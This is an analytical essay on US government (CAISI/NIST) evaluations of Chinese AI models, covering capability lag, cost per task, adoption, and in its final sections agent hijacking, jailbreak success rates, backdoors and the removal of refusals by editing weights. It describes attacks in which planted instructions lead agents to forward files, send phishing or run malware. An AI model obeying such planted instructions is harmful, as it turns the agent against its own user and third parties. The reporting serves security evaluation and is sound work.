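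GLM-5.2 did hardly better than V4 on the tests that both took, so the fall in the lag from eight months to six within a few weeks may not mean that Chinese models are catching up rapidly.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 39.3 |
| PortBench | 43.8 | 41.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| FrontierScience | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90.4 | 91.4 |

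Only the hacking score differs by more than chance could easily produce. Yet CAISI matched V4 to a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 to one from December. The tests had changed between the two estimates. The 15 benchmarks used for GLM-5.2 leave out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by the most, and add ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits that V4 hadn't taken. Choosing the tests in advance doesn't make the lags in two reports comparable. To show that the gap had narrowed, CAISI would have to plot both models on one chart, using the same tests, and compare their lags.

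### One number for uneven skills

Under the one-parameter model, the more capable of two AI models is more likely to solve every task. V4's results don't fit this well, because it matches Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science but is far behind in hacking and abstract reasoning. A mathematics teacher and a security officer would reasonably give different lags for V4, and neither needs the overall average of eight months.

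CAISI partly answers this objection by publishing the separate scores. It also fitted a separate statistical model for cyber, which showed GLM-5.2 performing similarly to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cyber and six overall. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated the cyber gap for open-weight models in general at 4–7 months, a figure it repeats in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

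A more technical worry is that exam researchers developed IRT for large groups of people taking relatively short tests, whereas CAISI has only 35 models and well over a thousand tasks. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of estimating ability, using simulated test results so that they knew the true abilities. They simulated 18,000 sets of conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. The classical methods sometimes became too demanding to run on large benchmarks, and the faster methods could rank models unreliably when there were few models or their abilities clustered unevenly.

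This doesn't show that CAISI's ranking is wrong. A one-parameter model can be fitted with less data than the more elaborate versions, and CAISI says it predicts results well. A 460-point gap is also much easier to estimate correctly than the order of two nearly equal models. But the 28-point interval assumes that the one-parameter model is correct, so the true uncertainty is larger. CAISI said in May that it would publish a fuller account of its method, which should help outsiders judge how much larger.

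### Straight lines and release dates

CAISI's trend lines assume that ability rises at a steady rate, but over longer periods the rate has changed. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), found that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed in April 2024. A straight line through models from before and after that change would fit neither period. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI starts its lines with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and progress since then looks fairly steady. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen linearly by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024.

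Capability advances in steps as models are released, however, so the measured lag also depends on how one treats the time between releases. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) describes the options. Matching a Chinese model to the nearest weaker American model gives a longer lag, while matching it to the nearest stronger one gives a shorter lag. Comparing trend lines smooths out the steps but may hide a real change of pace.

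The estimated lag depends on whether the count starts when American models got near the Chinese model's level or when they passed it. In Epoch AI's table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi was eight months behind by the first count and five months behind by the second. CAISI's match between V4 and GPT-5 uses the earlier starting point. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the best American model was no better than the Chinese one, allowing a difference of one point. Its lag figures therefore tend to be lower even when the two organizations agree on how good the models are. They roughly agree on the best Chinese models of April 2026, which both place near GPT-5.

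A release date also doesn't reliably show when a company first had a capability. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so a lag behind o3 is four months longer if measured from the announcement. The V4 report compares only publicly released models, which excludes Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic launched that model for a limited group of users on April 7, 2026, and according to scaling01, its staff had been using a version since February 24. The GLM-5.2 report includes Mythos Preview.

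Adding Mythos Preview can steepen the American trend line, but it doesn't change the date American models passed V4's level. It matters more for interpreting the lag, because a comparison of public models understates the American lead if American companies hold back their best models. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but scaling01 thinks American companies do more safety testing before release, which could add about a month to the true gap.

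### Other estimates of the gap

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and some observers thought the American lead had almost gone. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) said China was apparently erasing the lead rapidly. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) said the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Chow's article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which is owned by Alibaba, and Alibaba's models were among those that prompted the remark. CAISI and UK AISI tested K3 only on cyber tasks, so their assessment did not estimate an overall lag that could be compared with these claims.

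Moonshot's own results for K3 resembled DeepSeek's for V4. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested agentic tasks or vision, and none tested cyber skills or pure reasoning. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

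scaling01 then estimated K3's lag on two indexes. One was the ECI, with a preliminary score for K3 computed from the available benchmarks. The other was the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, in which agents and short coding tasks made up 58% of the weight. These estimates, along with CAISI's and Epoch AI's, differ partly in what they compare.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
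|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models on the ECI, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on CAISI's tests | About 6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the ECI | 4.4 to 5.3, or 6.1 between trend lines |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6, or 2.9 between trend lines |

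The second row compares open-weight with closed models, but it is a fair guide to China because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The 14-month maximum in the first row dates from the long period before May 2024, when a Chinese model overtook GPT-4. CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the high end for 2026, partly because of its dating method. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, allowed for a lag of 3 to 12 months in a 2026 report, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

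The lowest figures come from the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 regards as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability. That seems right, and many buyers care most about usefulness. The index is less informative for a government that wants to know when Chinese models will match the current abilities of the best American ones.

### Small gaps in score, long gaps in time

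Many published estimates of the American lead are percentages. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Such figures can be consistent with a lag of eight months.

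A percentage difference means little on a scale without a natural zero. V4's 800 points are 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the odds on every task would stay the same, but V4 would be only 20% behind. The ECI has the same problem. Kimi K2.6 scored just 4% below GPT-5.5 on it, but its score was close to that of GPT-5, which came out more than eight months earlier.

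When scores are percentages of tasks solved, the gap between models depends on how hard the tasks are. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on PUMaC 2024, a mathematics competition, but were 39 points apart on CTF-Archive-Diamond. An average over mostly easy tests would show a gap of a few points even if the models were far apart on hard ones.

A lag in months also depends on how fast American models improve, since it is roughly the gap in ability divided by that rate. Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 ECI points a year for the frontier since the first reasoning models, and 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A gap of seven points is therefore six months of progress at the faster rate and fourteen months at the slower one. If American progress speeds up and China stays eight months behind, the gap in ability grows.

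A new American release can also widen the score gap without changing the lag. V4 scored 199 points below Opus 4.6 and 460 below GPT-5.5, which came out eleven weeks after Opus. V4's lag is eight months in either case, because the lag depends on when American models reached about 800 points.

Gaps in score can be unstable. In late October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index, according to 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026). By early December the gap was 18 points, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). A new version of the index had raised the weight of non-public questions to 60% and that of complex agent tasks to 55%, which probably caused most of the increase from 3 points to 12. The gap then grew to 18 points as the best American score rose seven points in little more than a month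 and the best Chinese score rose one. Chinese models lost ground under the new weights, which favored the same kinds of test that had put V4 behind in CAISI's evaluation.

These figures measure past lags and don't forecast when Chinese models will catch up. A lag of eight months means that American models were at V4's level eight months earlier, but a Chinese model won't necessarily match GPT-5.5 eight months later. scaling01 estimated both the lag and the catch-up time from the same data. K3 was about five months behind on the ECI, but on the Chinese trend line, no model would reach the estimated level of Mythos Preview until March 2027, eleven months after that model's launch.

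The lag would also change if American companies deliberately slowed development. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what Chinese developers achieve with their own computing power, talent and data from what they get from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips or by training on the answers of American models. The more Chinese developers depend on American models, the more they would slow down if American companies did. A measured lag combines both sources of progress, so it doesn't show how much of the American lead would remain after a deliberate slowdown.

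## Cost and adoption

AI companies usually charge by the token, but customers want finished work, and models differ in how many tokens they need to finish it. If a model costs $1 per million tokens and uses 300,000 on a task, the task costs 30 cents. A model that costs $2 per million tokens but uses only 100,000 does the same task for 20 cents. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* argues that cost per task matters more than cost per token. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos, which may cost five times as much per token as Opus but can solve the same problem with fewer tokens.

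CAISI also compares models by cost per task. It found in 2025 that DeepSeek V3.1 cost more than a comparable American model, and in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly cost less.

### Spending on tasks that both models solve

According to NIST's page on V4, CAISI compares costs by picking a US model of similar ability and giving both models the same benchmarks. It keeps only the tasks that both models solved, works out what each model's tokens would have cost at the developer's listed prices, and averages the results for each benchmark.

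Comparing costs only on tasks that both models solved keeps a model from looking cheap because it solved only the easy ones, but it also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI's set of hacking challenges, V4 and its American counterpart each solved about 32%, so the comparison excludes at least two-thirds of each model's attempts. Customers pay for failed attempts too, and an agent that can't solve a task may keep working until its budget runs out.

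Suppose two agents each solve one task in three. Agent A costs $1 when it succeeds and $2 when it fails, while agent B costs $1.20 either way. By CAISI's method, A is 17% cheaper. But the customer also pays for two failures for every solved task, so each solved task costs $5 in total with A and $3.60 with B.

### The 2025 result

In September 2025, NIST reported that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 to perform at a similar level across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the US model as GPT-5-mini. Ticong attributes the difference partly to V3.1's limited context window (the amount of text it can handle at once), which meant it needed extra passes to process long tasks.

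In its heading for this finding, NIST claimed that DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but the 35% figure compares one DeepSeek model with one American model. The finding didn't show that American models were cheaper in general, though it was still useful to buyers, who need only one cheaper equivalent.

The result also depends on which host's prices are used, because any company can host an open-weight model and set its own prices. Princeton University's HAL leaderboard, which tracks what agents cost to run, has two pages for DeepSeek's V3.1 model, both showing 20% accuracy on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark. The page titled *DeepSeek V3.1* lists prices of $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.80 per million output tokens, and a total benchmark cost of $4.38. The page titled *DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025)* lists prices of $0.60 and $1.70, and a total of $12.55. Both totals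 are consistent with a run of about 18.5 million input tokens and 0.8 million output tokens, so the prices alone could explain the nearly threefold difference.

According to CryptoRank, CAISI's 2025 comparison left out a DeepSeek price cut of more than 50%. If V3.1's cost per task had fallen by half, the model would have been about 23% cheaper than GPT-5-mini, reversing CAISI's finding that it was more expensive.

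### The 2026 reversal

CAISI compared the cost of V4 Pro with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of them, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across all seven. CAISI left out two other benchmarks because its cost method can't yet handle PortBench, which gives partial credit, and GPT-5.4 mini's run on ARC-AGI-2 had technical problems.

The calculation used these prices per million tokens:

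| Type of token | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Cached input is recently processed text, such as an agent's record of its earlier steps. Take an agent task with 50,000 tokens of fresh input, 500,000 of cached input and 20,000 of output:

V4: (0.05 × $1.74) + (0.5 × $0.0145) + (0.02 × $3.48) = $0.164

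GPT-5.4 mini: (0.05 × $0.75) + (0.5 × $0.075) + (0.02 × $4.50) = $0.165

The task costs about 16 cents on either V4 or GPT-5.4 mini. A task with the same output, but with 200,000 tokens of new documents to read and no cached input, costs 42 cents on V4 and 24 cents on GPT-5.4 mini. V4 suits work that involves a lot of writing or rereading, while GPT-5.4 mini suits work with a lot of new material to read.

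These examples assume that both models use the same number of tokens, but CAISI measured how many each one used. Five of the seven benchmarks consist of science or mathematics questions, where nearly all the tokens are output. On such tests, V4's prices make it only about 23% cheaper for the same number of tokens, so any larger saving would mean that V4 also produced fewer tokens.

Lower token prices don't explain how DeepSeek reversed the 2025 result, since V4's output price in CAISI's table is about twice the higher of Princeton's two prices for V3.1. American prices had also risen, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. CAISI changed both the reference model and the benchmarks between the two comparisons, so the results can't show how much of the reversal came from improvements at DeepSeek.

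### One reference model

CAISI chose a reference model for V4 by ruling out US models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained. Its ability score of 749 was close to V4's 800, so the match was reasonable.

The price filter is harder to defend, because the reason to measure cost per task is that price per token can mislead. A model with a higher price per token might still cost less than V4 on some tasks if it uses few enough tokens, but CAISI excluded such models before comparing costs.

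When there is only one reference model, its developer's pricing can also decide the result. If OpenAI had halved the price of GPT-5.4 mini, V4's largest advantage would have shrunk from 53% to 6%, and V4 would have been more expensive on most of the benchmarks. NIST nevertheless concluded that V4 was more cost efficient than "other models of similar capability", again using the plural. This loose wording is poor evidence of bias, because NIST generalized from one American model in both years, and the conclusion went against DeepSeek in 2025 but favored it in 2026.

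Within three months, price changes and new releases had left CAISI's comparison of little use to anyone choosing a model. By late July 2026, V4 Pro's output cost about $0.87 per million tokens, a quarter of the price CAISI had used, according to Fortune (2026). That change alone would cut the first example from 16 cents to 11. DeepSeek also released a new version of its smaller V4 Flash at about 28 cents, and OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after launch, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). The new Flash outscored V4 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index by 50 points to 44, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

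Not all Chinese models are cheap. Fortune reported that a million output tokens cost $4.40 with GLM-5.2, almost the same as GPT-5.4 mini in CAISI's table, and $15 with Kimi K3. Anthropic's Fable cost $50.

### Running the weights yourself

A company that runs V4 on its own machines pays DeepSeek nothing. It pays for GPUs, electricity and staff, and its cost per token depends largely on how busy the machines are. If a server costs $24 an hour, a million tokens cost $1.20 when it produces 20 million an hour, but $24 when the company has work for only one million. A hospital with a few hundred queries a day could therefore pay far more per task than DeepSeek's price list suggests, while a company with steady heavy use might pay less.

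CAISI calculated V4's costs from DeepSeek's prices, not from the cost of the GPUs it rented. Its cost results therefore apply to customers who buy access from DeepSeek, which a security-minded American organization is unlikely to do. Organizations that must host a model themselves can't choose GPT-5.4 mini, so they would need to compare V4 with other open-weight models in GPU hours per solved task.

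### What counts as adoption

Adoption means how many people and organizations use a model, and how much. Nobody can measure this directly for open-weight models because, as Stanford HAI points out, users can run them on any suitable computer and no central source records all of that use. Researchers instead estimate it from downloads, the number of new models built from an existing one, and traffic on services that pass requests to many companies' models.

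CAISI's best-known adoption figure is the nearly 1,000% rise in downloads of DeepSeek models between January and September 2025. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, that January, so the count started from a low base. Downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models rose by 135% over the same period, according to CryptoRank, but Qwen was already far larger. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 942 million cumulative downloads for Qwen by March 2026. DeepSeek had 128 million in January. CAISI has not published an evaluation devoted to Qwen, although it included one Qwen model in a censorship test.

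CAISI also looked at OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Ticong reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries there in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model that CAISI used as a baseline.

NIST found that in the month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. R1 and gpt-oss were both unusually popular. By May 2026, R1 had more downloads than any other model in Lambert and Brand's largest size class, and the two versions of gpt-oss each led a smaller class.

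Small models get more downloads because they are cheaper to run and developers often use them in automated tests. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. They correct for this by dividing a model's downloads by those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. Kimi K2 Thinking scored around 1, which is respectable for a very large model. The larger of the two gpt-oss models scored about 20 after six months, so it was much more popular for its size.

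CAISI's finding was correct for the first month but was a poor predictor of Moonshot's later adoption. The next version, Kimi K2.5, rose on the same measure from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after 90 days, and it had 11.7 million downloads by late May 2026.

### What downloads miss

Hugging Face's download figures count requests for a model's files. If a company's test software fetches the same small model every night, each fetch can add to the total. A cloud provider may download a model once and serve thousands of customers from that copy. The count also leaves out people who use DeepSeek's chat app or get the weights from another site, such as ModelScope. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27% of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand tracked on OpenRouter within about a month of its release, without a comparable number of downloads.

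Derived models are stronger evidence of use, since someone has adapted the original. Chinese models were the basis for 10% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026, and almost all of that 70% came from Qwen. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives. Many of them may have hardly any users, whereas the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi and sells it as a product. Composer 2 counts as only one derivative however many people use it, and isn't counted at all if Cursor keeps the weights private.

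### Current use

OpenRouter's figures show a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models, but published shares refer to different totals.

| Period | Chinese share of tokens | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 average | 11% | All OpenRouter traffic | The Decoder |
| January 2026 | 73% | Leading open-weight models only | Lambert and Brand |
| Weekly from February 8, 2026 | Over 30%, at times 46% | All OpenRouter traffic | The Decoder |
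| One week in July 2026 | 57% | Use by US firms | Fortune |
| September 7–13, 2026 | 48% | All OpenRouter traffic | Yicai Global |
| Week ending November 22, 2026 | 53% | All OpenRouter traffic | Yicai Global |

The last two shares are based on token counts in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Yicai seems to count only the top-ranked models from each country, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher. In the November week, Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens, although their volume fell 6.7% from the week before while total traffic grew.

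A model's share of tokens doesn't measure its share of users or of useful work. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), agents accounted for 79% of the platform's tokens by November, up from 19% in December 2025. Agents reread so much text that one programmer with an agent can use more tokens than hundreds of people asking short questions.

Low prices also make the Chinese models' share of tokens larger than their share of spending. If Chinese models handled 53% of tokens at $1 per million and American models handled the rest at $10, the Chinese models would earn only about 10% of the revenue. Spending data look very different from OpenRouter's traffic. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites figures from Ramp, a company that tracks its business customers' spending, and concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic still dominate what American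 businesses buy, but that at least a minor shift is underway.

OpenRouter's customers aren't typical. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* notes that they tend to be independent developers, and a large company with its own OpenAI contract has little need for the service. But some established companies do use Chinese models. Coinbase's chief executive said the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM, and DoorDash uses Kimi for "lower-level" coding work. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

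Airbnb described its use of Chinese models as "limited" and said it ran only through US-based providers. Companies have a reason to play down such use, since a House inquiry is investigating several of them by name. Use through an American host also adds little to Hugging Face's download count and may appear in spending data as a payment to an American company.

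## Agent hijacking, jailbreaks and weak safeguards

In September 2025, NIST warned that DeepSeek's "security shortcomings" could endanger developers, consumers and the country. "Security" here can refer to at least four risks, which differ in who causes the harm and who suffers it.

In agent hijacking, an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads, which can make the agent harm its own user, for example by forwarding confidential files. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the victims are mainly other people, such as the targets of a phishing email that the model helped write.

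A backdoor comes from the developer, who could, for example, secretly train a coding model to write insecure programs whenever a certain phrase appears, harming whoever runs the model. The fourth risk requires no attack. People who use DeepSeek's own app send their text to servers in China and have little control over what happens to it there.

| Risk | Who causes it | Who bears it | Does running the weights yourself remove it? | Did CAISI test it? |
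|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | An outsider | The agent's user and their contacts | No | Yes |
| Jailbreak | The model's own user | Targets of the misuse, and any company offering the model | No | Yes |
| Backdoor | The developer | Whoever runs the model | No | No search among its main findings |
| Data sent to China | The company running the service | The service's users | Yes | No |

CAISI ran its own copies of the Chinese models, so its results contain no information about how DeepSeek handles its customers' data.

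### How a hijacking test works

An AI agent's model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and outside data, such as a stranger's email, as a single stream of text, and it has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) traces hijacking to this lack of separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

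CAISI's early experiments used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces built by researchers at ETH Zurich. In each scenario, the agent gets an ordinary task from its user and comes across data containing an attack. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. CAISI added more damaging attacker tasks, such as running an unknown program or emailing phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. It published its additions, so outsiders can run similar tests.

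How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the attacker's effort. The strongest existing attack hijacked agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of scenarios. CAISI and UK AISI then raised the rate to 81% with new attacks designed for that model, which they developed on some user tasks and tested on others. An agent that resists existing attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to new ones designed for it.

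Repeating an attack also makes it more likely to succeed. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate against Sonnet rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every task had the same 57% chance and each attempt were independent, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The actual rate was lower because attacks on some tasks kept failing when repeated. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately for this reason, and because a hijacked agent that sends a harmless email does much less damage than one that runs a stranger's program.

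### "12 times more likely"

According to NIST, agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average "12 times more likely" than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

The release doesn't give the two rates behind this ratio, and very different pairs of rates produce the same one:

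| US rate | Rate 12 times as high | Extra hijackings per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 12% | 11 |
| 4% | 48% | 44 |
| 8% | 96% | 88 |

A company might accept a model with the 6% rate and add its own precautions, but few companies would give a model with the 96% rate access to their email. If 12 is the ratio of two average rates, the American average was at most 8.3%, because DeepSeek's average can't exceed 100%.

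A small base rate also makes the ratio unstable. If 100 attacks hijack an American model twice and a DeepSeek model 24 times, the ratio is 12. One more success against the American model lowers it to 8, and one fewer raises it to 24, although the DeepSeek model is as vulnerable as before.

News coverage of the full report gave some results for particular attacks. Ticong reported that the original R1 tried to send two-factor login codes to the attacker in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models. According to Daily Security Review, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts in one set of tests, while the leading American model produced none. These figures can't be used to work out the rates for R1-0528, but they make it unlikely that DeepSeek's weakness was trivial.

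The American rate of 4% isn't very reassuring either. If an attacker could try 25 times and each attempt were independent, a 4% chance of success would grow to 64%, and a 37% chance would become a near certainty. DeepSeek's rate would then be less than twice the American rate, down from about nine times. DeepSeek's model would still be the worse choice, but neither would be safe to leave unsupervised with an inbox that accepts unlimited messages from strangers.

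### Differences among American models

All the American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the results of a large hacking contest suggest that this matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Three CAISI employees co-wrote the paper. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user in its final answer.

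At least one attack succeeded against every model. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was the hardest to hijack, with an attack success rate of 0.5%. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst result in the contest. Gemini's rate was 17 times that of Opus, a larger ratio than NIST reported between DeepSeek and the American models.

After the contest, the organizers collected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all the models and two additional ones. (Models that can't read images faced 2,449.)

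| Model | Developer | Share of collected attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google (US) | 16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | 30% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (China) | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google (US) | 45% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Amazon (US) | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Alibaba (China) | 53% |

The contest supports a narrow reading of CAISI's result, that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to hijack than DeepSeek's. At least one attack succeeded against V3.1 in every scenario it faced, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37. The contest gives little support to a general claim that American agents are secure and Chinese ones are not. The collection includes more attacks from the models that were easiest to hijack, which somewhat disadvantages those models. Even so, Moonshot's models fall between two generations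 of Google's, and Amazon's is nearly level with Alibaba's.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to hijack. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both score about 85% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, but Gemini's hijacking rate was nearly twice Kimi's. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also stresses that capability doesn't predict robustness.

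The ranking can change with the type of attack. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested attacks on the resources that agents use. In the same agent software, these attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time against GPT-5.5, 84.1% against DeepSeek V4 Pro and 82.8% against Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

### Jailbreaks in 2025

NIST reported that when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests and the US reference models responded to 8%. The ratio is again about 12, and the gap is 86 percentage points. Ticong gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models, on requests that included phishing and malware.

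The requests were openly malicious, so a model could refuse them with little effect on honest users, which makes DeepSeek's result hard to excuse. But the figure counts responses regardless of how useful they would be to a criminal, so instructions that anyone could find with a search engine count as much as expert advice.

Dyos (2025) reported in February, in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, that researchers had got past DeepSeek's safeguards in every attempt. CAISI later added a comparison with American models.

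Later results for DeepSeek's models vary widely. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 9.6% of the time against DeepSeek V3.2 and 45.3% against its variant V3.2-Speciale. Three months later, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine found in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that V4 Pro refused every harmful request they made directly but complied in 98–100% of cases when they used jailbreaks, including one already published for V3.2. V3.2 was therefore probably less secure than its 9.6% rate suggests. A jailbreak rate depends on the attack as much as on the model, so a tester who doesn't know the best attack will underestimate the model's vulnerability.

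### GLM-5.2 under attack

The July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was more favorable. CAISI used HijackEval, its private benchmark set in a simulated office. From 31 attacks collected from public sources, it picked the one that worked best against each model for each of four malicious tasks and each of three routes (an email, a calendar event or a document). It then used those attacks in new scenarios. CAISI reports that none of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

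Even if all 100 attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. Developers can also train their models to resist published attacks, much as the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the old attacks but not the new ones that CAISI and UK AISI wrote.

CAISI therefore also used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to each model, and tracked how the success rate of the best attack rose as the system tried more candidates. GLM-5.2 resisted attack for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Because the search covered only one malicious task and one route, with five runs per model, CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. Its description of the security tests names two others, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, both Chinese.

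This comparison within one report is more reliable than one with the 12-fold ratio from 2025, which came from different attacks. It indicates that Chinese developers differ from one another, as American developers did in the contest.

### Hacking requests and biology questions

To test GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse, CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose. It gave each model the requests directly, then again using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without the jailbreak. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, because a jailbroken model may respond at length without saying anything useful. The jailbreak that worked best on GLM-5.2 tended to reduce the relevant detail in its answers.

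This is very different from R1-0528's 94%, although the requests, the jailbreaks and probably the scoring had changed. The refusals also depended on the stated purpose. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it exploit-building tasks with no stated purpose, and CAISI and UK AISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent such work either.

Z.ai did worse on biology. Its GLM-5.2 answered fewer of CAISI's sensitive questions than the other Chinese models but far more than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a confident, detailed mistake counted as much as real help. A high refusal rate also has a downside, because biologists may have good reasons to ask sensitive questions, and CAISI's benchmark doesn't measure how often a model refuses legitimate researchers.

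The American models also had more protection in these tests. Their developers add system-level safeguards, which can include classifiers (separate programs that check the text for dangerous subjects). CAISI left these safeguards on for the security and safeguard tests to match what the public gets, and it ran the Chinese models without any, as someone hosting them privately might. This is a fair comparison of what someone could get from each model by misusing it, but a poorer one of how well Z.ai and Anthropic train their models to refuse, because some of the refusals may have come from Anthropic's filters.

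### Safeguards that a user can remove

CAISI tested every model with its trained refusals intact, but anyone who has a model's weights can edit them. One such edit, called abliteration, stops the model from refusing, so the user doesn't need a jailbreak.

CAISI calls its safeguard results a "lower bound" because they measure only how easily someone can misuse a model through prompts. If GLM-5.2 refuses 28 of 30 malicious requests, someone who can only write prompts gets two answers, while someone who has removed the model's refusals might get all 30. Users don't need to edit the model themselves, since others publish altered models, such as Hartford's "uncensored" Dolphin.

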